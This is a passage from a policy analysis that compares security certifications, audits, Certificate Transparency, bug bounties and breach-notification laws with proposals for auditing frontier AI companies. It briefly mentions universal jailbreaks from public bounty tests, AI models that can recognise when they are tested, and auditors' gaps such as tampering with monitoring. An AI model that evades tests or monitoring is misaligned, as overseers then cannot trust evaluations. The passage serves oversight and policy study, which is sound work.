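Certified firms would make 79% fewer claims under these assumptions, even if the certificate prevented none. The assumptions are extreme, so some of the real gap in claims is probably due to the controls, but a firm can apply those without buying the certificate.

DSIT's evaluation also found signs of selection. It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, although DSIT warns that they may be overconfident. In interviews, some said that applying had revealed weaknesses they then fixed, which is better evidence that the scheme had an effect.

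The evidence about suppliers is weaker. The minister said that organisations which require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the survey, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. It gives no comparison with similar businesses that did not.

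Whether selection matters depends on who is using the certificate. A buyer choosing between two suppliers benefits from picking the safer one, whatever made it safer, so a certificate that only attracts careful firms is still useful. TRUSTe's seal failed this test because it attracted less trustworthy firms. A government that makes the certificate compulsory needs it to change what firms do, because careless firms will then get it too. Of certificate holders, 35% first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing these firms' claims before and after certification would test the scheme better than comparing everyone with a certificate to everyone without.

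### Voluntary and compulsory security in hospitals

American hospitals are useful to researchers because they must disclose breaches by law and because detailed records of their security spending exist. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* (Johnson, 2013) describes a study by Eric Johnson and Juhee Kwon of 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one, and got more protection for their money.

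The study also found that outside pressure, such as regulation, weakened the benefit of investing early. Compulsory spending was less effective than voluntary spending, though not necessarily useless. One explanation is that hospitals under orders buy what the rule requires rather than what they need. Selection could also contribute, since managers who invest without being told to may run their hospitals more carefully in other ways.

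Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied a similar difference in how hospitals adopt security. Some change how they work (substantive adoption), while others acquire the technology without changing much (symbolic adoption). Angst et al. argue that this difference affects how much a hospital benefits from its security spending. Two hospitals could therefore spend the same amount to meet the same requirements and end up with different levels of protection.

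*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) examined something closer to a certificate. Under a federal programme, hospitals attested that they were making "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included protecting them. The study matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, then compared how breaches changed in each group. For example, if breaches fell from 10 to 6 per 100 hospitals in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second, the estimated effect of attestation would be 3 fewer breaches per 100 hospitals. This method accounts for differences between hospitals that stay constant over time, such as better management throughout, but not for other changes that happen at the same time as attestation, such as the arrival of a new manager who improves everything.

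The results depended on the type of breach:

| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Internal and accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious | No link | No link |

A hospital that prepares for a deadline may fix its obvious weaknesses and then stop, which would explain the first row. The early rise in accidents could be due to staff learning unfamiliar systems, or to hospitals noticing mistakes they used to miss. Attestation made no difference to malicious insiders, which is unsurprising because they already have permission to use the systems they abuse.

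Some outside rules are less limited. Wattal's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure* describes a study of more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015, some of which joined exchanges for sharing patient records. Joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35% and led hospitals to adopt more security software. The reduction was larger in states with laws on the security of exchanges. Although membership isn't a certificate, members are exposed to one another's weaknesses, so they have more reason than a distant regulator to care whether the rules work.

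### What happens when auditors improve

The best evidence that examinations prevent breaches comes from ordinary financial audits. Auditors of public companies have to test the computer controls behind the accounts, such as who can change a record, and the same controls often protect customer data. Liu (2023) explains in a draft of the research that simply comparing breach rates among different audit firms' clients would be misleading, because large companies with good controls tend to hire large audit firms. Those companies might have had few breaches whoever audited them.

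Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, avoided this problem by studying events that improved auditors' work but that their clients had not chosen. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, first inspected different audit firms at different times. After a firm's first inspection, its clients became less likely to suffer a data breach than clients of firms the PCAOB had not yet inspected.

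The second event was a breach at one of an auditor's clients. The auditor's other clients later had fewer breaches, although the effect took at least two years to appear. Liu found the same result among clients in other states, which makes it less likely that clients improved because they heard about the breach from a neighbour. *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) similarly reports that clean opinions from auditors who had experienced a client's breach were associated with fewer later breaches. This supports the Heartland chief executive's complaint that audit firms had not pooled their knowledge.

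Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, as they do their assessors in most security schemes. Liu's results therefore suggest that examinations can help even when the examined company pays for them, and that they help more when a public body inspects the examiners. But the studies compare better audits with worse ones, so they don't show that a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate reduces breaches. The reductions were also larger at companies that already had strong internal controls, so audits may do less for the companies that need the most help.

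### Controls that insurers find useful

Woods and Seymour, both affiliated with the cyber insurer Coalition, reviewed 18 studies that linked particular controls to real incidents. Eleven of the studies came from industry.

Hardening, which means removing or closing whatever an attacker could use, had the best results, followed by patching software promptly. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, while those that trained their staff were 1.76 times less likely. Coalition found that organisations running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. In an Israeli survey, 80% of organisations reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those that had adopted six easy controls, including regular updates and two-factor authentication.

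Two-factor authentication gave the oddest results. Microsoft found that it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's study of whole organisations it was the least effective of 11 controls, at 1.44. Incomplete adoption could explain much of this. Suppose a firm has 200 accounts, each with a 1% yearly chance of being broken into without the second factor and 0.01% with it. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one account is

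| Accounts with a second factor | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 180 of 200 | 20% |
| All 200 | 2% |

A firm that protects 90% of its accounts could tick the box on a questionnaire and still have ten times the risk of a firm that protects them all.

Most of these studies show only correlation. Organisations with two-factor authentication were also less likely to pay ransoms (69% paid, compared with 81% of those without it), but a second login step doesn't restore locked files, so these organisations were probably better run in general. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in its result. The overall ranking is more credible because hardening and patching rank highly, and a competent IT team can do both without buying much.

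Woods and Seymour go too far in concluding that policies which require specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk because results depend on how well an organisation applies them. Their evidence is a good argument against asking "do you have two-factor authentication?", but a checklist can require firms to list the accounts that lack it, and a tester can check the list. They also object that requiring firms to patch everything by a deadline wastes effort on flaws nobody exploits, but a rule could cover only the American government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

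### When a checklist helps

Cyber Essentials and the insurers' findings suggest three conditions under which a checklist is likely to reduce harm:

1. The attacks are known and fairly stable, so that the list can address what attackers will actually do.
2. Somebody has tested the effect of each control, preferably on real incidents.
3. An examiner can verify cheaply that the control works throughout the organisation.

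The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Cyber Essentials is cheap partly because the basic certificate relies on self-assessment, so it has some of the weakness that Anderson sees in ISO 27001. Thorough examination can be expensive. Schoenfeld found that SOC audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees, equivalent to about 3,000 hours of work. Few small firms could afford that.

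*Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on Cyber Essentials, notes that attackers have compromised prominent British organisations that held the certificate at the time. The scheme issues tens of thousands of certificates a year, so some certified organisations would be compromised even if it worked well.

### Which AI safety practices qualify

Some AI safety practices meet these conditions much better than others:

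| Practice | Known attack or failure | Tested effect | Cheap to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security controls around model weights | Yes, for common attacks | Yes, mostly through correlations | Mostly |
| Keeping test environments off the internet | Yes, since the 2026 incidents | Little data | Yes, with inside access |
| Blocking published jailbreaks | Yes | In tests, but not on real harm | Yes |
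| Keeping penalties away from a model's written reasoning | Yes | One comparison of two training runs | No, it requires training records |
| Testing models for hidden bad intentions | Barely | No | No |

In AI, the strongest candidate for certification is the protection of model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards. A thief could get in through an unpatched server or an employee's stolen password, as at any other company, so the controls used elsewhere should help here too. An outside tester could check how many people can copy the weights, whether they all need a second factor to log in, and how quickly the company installs urgent patches.

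An ISO 27001 certificate does not establish that an organisation has basic security controls in place. In the British survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but the result suggests that customers should ask about these controls even when a developer has a more prestigious certificate.

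Such and colleagues also excluded skilled attackers who pursue a particular target, which leaves a large gap. A foreign intelligence service has much more reason to pursue a frontier AI company than to pursue a hotel. Passing the checklist would show that ordinary criminals would struggle to steal the company's model weights, and the company should describe the result that way.

Jailbreaks meet the first and third conditions only for a short time. An examiner can replay a thousand published attacks overnight, but people who want harmful help will look for new ones. Such a test is still worth requiring as a minimum, because anyone could search online for an attack that works on a model that fails it. The test would need frequent updates, as malware protection does.

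Tests for hidden bad intentions in AI models are the furthest from being controls with a known effect. Researchers have few confirmed real-world cases to learn from and no remedy proven to work, and models can often recognise a test. If a checklist required these tests, an examiner could easily confirm that a company had run them, but the certificate would show only that they took place. Companies should still run the tests and publish the results, because doing so might eventually produce a control with a known effect.

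## How security moved from paperwork to attack, disclosure and public records

Some official examinations consist of reading the manufacturer's documents. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson writes that the US FDA has about half a day of engineering effort for each medical device and doesn't get the device itself. By comparison, Anderson and colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses.

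Anderson's rough measure of assurance for a new product is whether capable, motivated people have attacked it enough. After release, assurance increasingly depends on how long and how diligently the vendor will repair the product. Security practitioners have developed four kinds of evidence that fit this view better than a certificate: public records, organised attacks, breach disclosures and outside measurements. These are harder for a company to fake because other people produce or check them.

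### DigiNotar

Web browsers rely on certificates, small files that link a website's name to its encryption key. Companies known as certificate authorities issue them after checking that the applicant controls the site. In 2011 a typical browser trusted about 600 authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Any of them could issue a certificate for any website, so an attacker who broke into the weakest one could impersonate Google. Websites gained little by choosing a more careful authority, because a careless one could still issue a certificate to an impostor.

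DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued certificates for government services as well as ordinary websites. An independent auditor examined it every year against the European standard for certificate authorities, and PricewaterhouseCoopers certified that its "management system for issuance of certificates" complied. The security company Fox-IT later investigated a breach there. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, give the main events of 2011:

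- **17 June:** An intruder broke into web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network.
- **1 July:** The intruder reached the servers that issued certificates. They had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder tunnelled through other computers on the network.
- **10 July:** The intruder issued the first false certificate.
- **19 July:** DigiNotar detected the breach. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and soon believed it had contained the attack.
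- **28 August:** Somebody publicly posted a false certificate for Google's sites. Attackers had already been using it for weeks to intercept traffic.

The interception affected roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. This figure comes from a count of internet addresses, and several people can share one address.

The intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers, and somebody had tampered with the logs. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt in September. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that the withdrawal of trust left the Dutch unable to buy and sell cars, clear customs electronically or purchase electricity on the international market.

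ENISA points out that DigiNotar had no antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and too little logging, despite its yearly audits. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, concluded that DigiNotar had broken the European standard on quite a few points. The standard was therefore not the only problem, since either the auditors missed violations or DigiNotar committed them between audits. DigiNotar also kept quiet about the breach for 40 days after detecting it, while people in Iran kept using Google, unaware that somebody might be reading their email.

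### Certificate Transparency

Ben Laurie and others at Google assumed that some authorities would always fail, and designed a system that makes false certificates hard to hide. Certificate Transparency works in four steps:

1. The authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which several independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
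3. The browser refuses any certificate that lacks enough timestamps, typically from at least two logs.
4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

Nobody has to trust the people who run a log, because anyone can check that it is complete and that nothing has disappeared from it. The check uses hashes. A hash function, written H here, turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains:

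root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies just two hashes, H(D) and H(H(A), H(B)). The person checking calculates H(C), combines it with those two hashes and compares the result with the signed root. If the operator had removed or changed C, the result would not match the root.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) certificates needs only 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs 30. A similar proof shows that today's log contains every entry from yesterday's, so the operator can add entries but cannot quietly delete them.

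Google first wanted every certificate to carry a full proof, but a log with copies in several places might need hours or days to produce one after a network failure. Certificate authorities would not accept the delay, so they get the signed promise instead. A dishonest log operator could exploit the waiting period. It could also show one version of the log to browsers and another to website owners, so browsers and owners need to compare the roots they have received.

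As Laurie notes, logs are useful only if somebody watches them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public internet directory service. Cloudflare operates logs and alerts its customers to false certificates, but it did not notice the ones for its own address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons: the alerts did not work for numerical addresses, the company had too many certificates to review by hand, and it had not switched on alerts for all its domains.

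Outsiders found the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its bug bounty programme and responded only after a third appeared on a public mailing list. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but called the discovery lucky because most software that uses this kind of service doesn't require certificates to be in a log. Cloudflare has since changed its alerts to leave out the certificates it manages itself, according to its *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

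Browser makers can also punish an authority that breaks the rules. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates issued after November 2024 by Entrust, a well-known authority, because of concerns about its compliance. Browser makers can be strict because they answer to users who would suffer from a false certificate and don't need the authority's business.

### Bounties, deadlines and attacks on banks

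Hostile review is examination by people who are rewarded for breaking a system. A bug bounty, for example, pays outsiders for each flaw they report. In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited more than 1,400 people to attack some of its public websites, and they found 138 valid flaws in about a month. The programme cost $150,000, and the defence secretary said a conventional audit would have cost more than $1 million.

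Bounties work only if the company handles reports honestly and competently. In 2016 Uber paid $100,000 through its bounty programme to two hackers who had stolen data on 57 million people, and had them sign agreements that misrepresented what they had done. A jury later convicted Uber's chief security officer of obstructing a federal investigation. Companies also have to sort through worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving many such reports written with AI.

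An uninvited researcher who finds a flaw needs some way to make the company fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details. If the vendor meets it, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix.

Vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 in 2018. Vendors may have put Google's reports ahead of other people's, so these figures don't show that they became faster in general. Publishing flaws on a fixed deadline can also expose users. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's planned repair, and Microsoft complained that holding to a fixed date could hurt its customers.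 But vendors would have little reason to hurry if they could extend the deadline at will.

Financial regulators organise attacks on banks. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar one, TIBER-EU, in 2018. A typical test has five stages:

1. The bank and the regulator agree which critical services the test will cover.
2. A specialist firm studies who would want to attack the bank and how they would do it.
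3. Professional attackers imitate those methods on the bank's live systems. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice and respond.
4. Attackers and defenders go through the attack together.
5. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator follows it up.

Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms chosen by regulators to undergo a test of this kind, normally at least every three years. The attack stage lasts at least 12 weeks. The firm still pays for the test, but it can't choose a trivial scope or hide the result from its regulator.

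These tests are expensive and can disrupt real payments. They also cover only a few scenarios, and a bank can change a lot in the three years between tests. The detailed results stay secret because they would help attackers break into the bank. Customers therefore have to trust the regulator, whereas anyone can inspect a certificate log.

### What breach notification achieved

California's law requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen took effect in 2003, and most other American states passed similar laws over the next few years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) measured the laws' effect by comparing changes in identity theft reported to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so.

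State breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Notification can help people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit records, and the prospect of bad publicity gives companies a reason to prevent breaches.

The effect is modest, but the evidence for it is better than the evidence for most certificates, because companies did not choose when their state passed a law. The measure is imperfect, since many victims never complain to the FTC. People who receive a notice may also be more likely to report a theft, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

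Notification laws also have drawbacks. At 50 cents a letter, a company that loses data on 10 million people must spend $5 million to notify them, and people who receive many letters may stop reading them. A company that never notices a breach has nothing to report, so the laws slightly weaken its reason to look. But the laws have been valuable to researchers, because the studies of hospitals and financial audits described earlier would have been much harder without a public record of breaches.

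### Security ratings

The outside scans that Bitsight and similar companies use to rate firms contain useful information. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Yang Liu and colleagues, 2015) combined 258 measurements of each organisation's network to predict which would suffer a security incident. The method identified about 90% of those that did and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest.

Such a forecast is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 firms suffer an incident in a year. The method would flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 others. The chance that a flagged firm will suffer an incident is then

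18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

An insurer could use this to set prices, because 16% is about eight times the average risk. But a customer who rejected every flagged firm would mostly be rejecting firms that would have no incident in the following year.

Ratings can also be unfair. A rater may attribute another company's computer to the firm being rated, or penalise a university for infected laptops on its guest network. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published principles for fair ratings, under which firms should be able to see how raters judged them and dispute mistakes. Goodhart's law also applies. A manager who wants a better rating may fix whatever the scanner can see and neglect internal systems, or block the scanner. Most fixes to what the scanner can see are still worthwhile, since attackers scan the internet too.

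### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, applies several of these ideas to frontier AI companies. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor could check. Higher levels require more access and rely less on what the company says.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
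|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problems | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spends months on tests, internal documents and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Undisclosed training and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
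| AAL-3 | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | The company has hidden no major training run, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Adds hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

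Suppose a company secretly trains a second model, more dangerous than its public one, for its own staff to use. An AAL-1 auditor tests the public model and has no reason to suspect that another exists. An AAL-2 auditor might hear about it in an interview but could easily miss it.

An AAL-3 auditor would also check how the company used its computers. If it owns 100,000 AI chips, it has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 66 million, the auditor would ask what happened to the other 6 million, which is enough to run about 8,300 chips all month. At AAL-4, the auditor would also use tamper-evident logs and inspect the hardware in case the company had falsified its records.

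The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. According to the paper, AAL-1 was already achievable in January 2026, and AAL-2 should become achievable by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Public documents don't make clear whether that happened. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but the paper calls both dates uncertain, and they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

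The audits would cover the whole company as well as its best-known model, and their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. If an auditor approved a model with a particular safety filter and the company then loosened the filter, the approval would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed the change. This would solve much of the problem of out-of-date certificates, if the auditor learned of the change.

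The levels don't establish how safe a company is. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Companies may therefore be tempted to advertise the level without the conclusion, much as some now advertise a SOC 2 badge without the report.

### Who would check the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that policymakers create an overseer of auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. The overseer would be a non-profit with standards subject to government approval. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. An inspection could involve having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access. To limit the influence of the AI and auditing industries, a significant part of the board would come from outside both.

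The case for an overseer is fairly strong, because companies had fewer data breaches after the PCAOB first inspected their financial auditors. But the PCAOB inspected a mature profession with many firms. An AI overseer might have only a few auditors, and if it expelled one, some companies would have nobody to examine them.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, consider who should set and enforce the rules for protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They then compared four options for AI:

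| Option | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | A branch of FedRAMP for AI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Low | Low | Low |

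These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. The compulsory regime would combine the government's own break-in attempts with inspections and protection for whistleblowers. The federal and industry schemes rely on vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors. Under self-regulation, the government could offer developers wider access to its attack tests, but they would not have to take part.

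Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is likely to become and whether the market gives companies enough reason to protect it. If a stolen model could help someone cause a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer, which favours compulsory rules. The federal option looks weaker after FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's GCC High, which so many agencies already used that the reviewers could hardly refuse it. An industry scheme would have more technical knowledge, but it would depend on companies joining voluntarily and might set easy standards to attract them.

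### Checking whether companies follow their own frameworks

An outside reviewer could start with the narrower question of whether a company does what its safety framework promises. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from reviewing whether the framework is adequate. A company that promises very little could easily pass a compliance review.

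These reviews are still useful, because a company's promises mean little unless someone checks that it keeps them. They may also reveal problems to the company's directors, since employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

The paper sets out three levels of ambition, and the difference between the lowest and the highest is large:

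| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with technical experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Those documents, internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
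| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues suggest a more minimalist review as one way to keep costs down, but this version comes close to security theater. A company could fail the review, carry on as before and truthfully announce that an outside firm had reviewed its safety framework. Keeping such a review private would be better than publicising it without the result.

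*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that compliance could become "a box-checking exercise" unless assessments test real-world security. The agenda, based on input from more than 20 specialists in industry, government and civil society, includes a proposal for test attacks led by governments, which can draw on intelligence about real adversaries. It says that no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states, so a company that passes an ordinary attack test may still be unprepared for an attack by one of them.

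They also want deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws, followed by a retest to check whether the repair worked. For continuous oversight, they point to the American nuclear power industry, where at least two government inspectors work full time at each operating site. And they call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusion and whether companies with good results have fewer incidents, a test few security certificates have ever had to pass.

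Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells attack tests and audits to AI laboratories and would benefit from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this prominently, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has contributors from organisations that evaluate or insure AI. The people who know most about such work often do it for a living, so these interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they do give governments a good reason to get independent advice before making audits compulsory.

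### What companies have tried so far

The first pilots gave outsiders a chance to disagree with a developer, but most covered a single model or report rather than a whole company. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models.

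Companies have also begun to pay people who find flaws in their safeguards. Over two months in 2024, Anthropic had 183 people attack a prototype system for blocking requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. In February 2025 it opened an improved version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

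The two results are not directly comparable, because the prototype refused so many harmless questions that it was impractical to use. But the public test found weaknesses in the version that people might have used, and Anthropic published the result. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biological safeguards. It chose the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. This is a reasonable precaution with dangerous information, but it leaves outsiders dependent on OpenAI to report what the participants found.

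Incident reporting has advanced mainly through legislation. California's reporting duties are already in force, and New York's are due to take effect in January 2027. *AI Security Priorities* ranked the sharing of information and incidents second in importance among all its proposals. The study of breach notification will be hard to repeat for AI, because the same few AI companies serve every American state, which leaves no comparison group without a reporting duty.

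OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, according to its November 2026 account of how it manages frontier risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might claim that a model will not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The developer would break this into smaller claims, each of which would need its own evidence. These might include that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a filter catches most of the answers the model should have refused, and that staff ban users who keep trying.

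This format makes hidden assumptions easier to find. Suppose each of those three safeguards fails against 5% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

of the time, or once in 8,000 attacks. But if an attack that fools the model always fools the filter and the staff as well, all three fail once in 20. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can ask for the evidence that the failures are independent.

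Safety cases can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The engineers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the document as a formality. OpenAI's safety cases would be more convincing if an outsider with full access were assigned to find the weakest step in each argument and could publish the result.

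### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of examiners

Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest companies. Gekker and colleagues put the price of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $1 million audit would add half a percent to the cost of a $200 million model. The larger expense may be the time of senior engineers and lawyers, who would have to answer questions and supervise access. Smaller developers would find audits harder to afford because some of the cost is the same whatever the company's size, which is a reason to reserve the most demanding audits for the most capable models.

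A better objection is that an auditor with deep access could leak the model's weights, or a description of the company's defences that would help someone else steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that various kinds of third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors work on their premises, recording which files the auditors open, and dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their material secret, though only on small systems not in production.

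Auditors often most need to see the information that companies most want to protect. Gekker and colleagues therefore argue that companies should not be able to veto access by citing commercial secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

The shortage of examiners will be the hardest problem to solve quickly. A full audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, computer security, company governance and sometimes biological weapons. Many people with these skills work for frontier AI companies or own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but allowing other experts who disclose their shares to do limited technical work. It also suggests training university researchers.

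Auditors may be reluctant to take on the riskiest models, because a small firm that missed a serious danger could be sued for far more than its fee. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. This would bring more auditors into the market, but it would also remove some of the penalty for a careless audit, so introducing the protection together with the overseer would be safest.

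## Where the comparison with AI safety holds and fails

Many proposals for auditing AI companies borrow from information security, so whether they will work depends partly on how similar the two fields are. Several people have compared the fields, and they disagree about how well information security's methods have worked.

### Earlier comparisons

Stewart Baker starts his account in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, in the 1960s. Until then, computers were kept in locked rooms that few people could enter. Time-sharing let several people use one machine at once, and defence and intelligence agencies began to worry that users would read one another's classified data. Many experts wanted to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker writes that this is still the closest thing to an answer, but he calls it "at best a partial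 success" and attributes its failures partly to politics.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) summarises Baker's paper and seven others, on fields from civil aviation to nanoscience. The experts agreed that early choices about how to test a technology are hard to undo. In aviation and medicine, a product has to pass strict tests before anyone can sell it. In cybersecurity and bank stress tests, the results may do more to inform people about risks than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft sells AI models, so it has an interest in tests that inform people about risks without blocking sales.

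Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, and Bruce are more hopeful in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025). They credit two laws with making companies and agencies design for security from the start: a federal act that made agencies map their systems and monitor them continuously, and California's breach notification law. Their main example of progress is zero trust, a network design that checks every access request, even one from inside the network. But they say cloud computing and remote work had already made the old approach unworkable, so engineers might have adopted zero trust without government pressure. Of the measures they praise, breach notification has the best evidence.

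*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops that two American think tanks, CSET and CNAS, held in 2022, where participants studied how five sectors had developed standards. The organisers chose cybersecurity as one of the five because it shares many of AI's difficulties, including adversaries, fast-changing methods and a shortage of skilled people, but has more mature rules. Even so, NIST took four years to finalise updates to its cybersecurity framework, which Narayanan and colleagues consider too slow for AI.

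Ee, O’Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adapt three approaches from security:

| Approach | What it involves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Listing the safety activities every developer needs, such as protection against dishonest staff, and the result each should achieve | Which activities matter most, and whether they cover every threat |
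| Lifecycle | Assigning safety work to each stage, from design to monitoring after release | Work that belongs to no single stage, and what other people do with AI |
| Threat-based | Cataloguing the methods attackers use or could use, with defences | Anything that goes wrong without an attacker |

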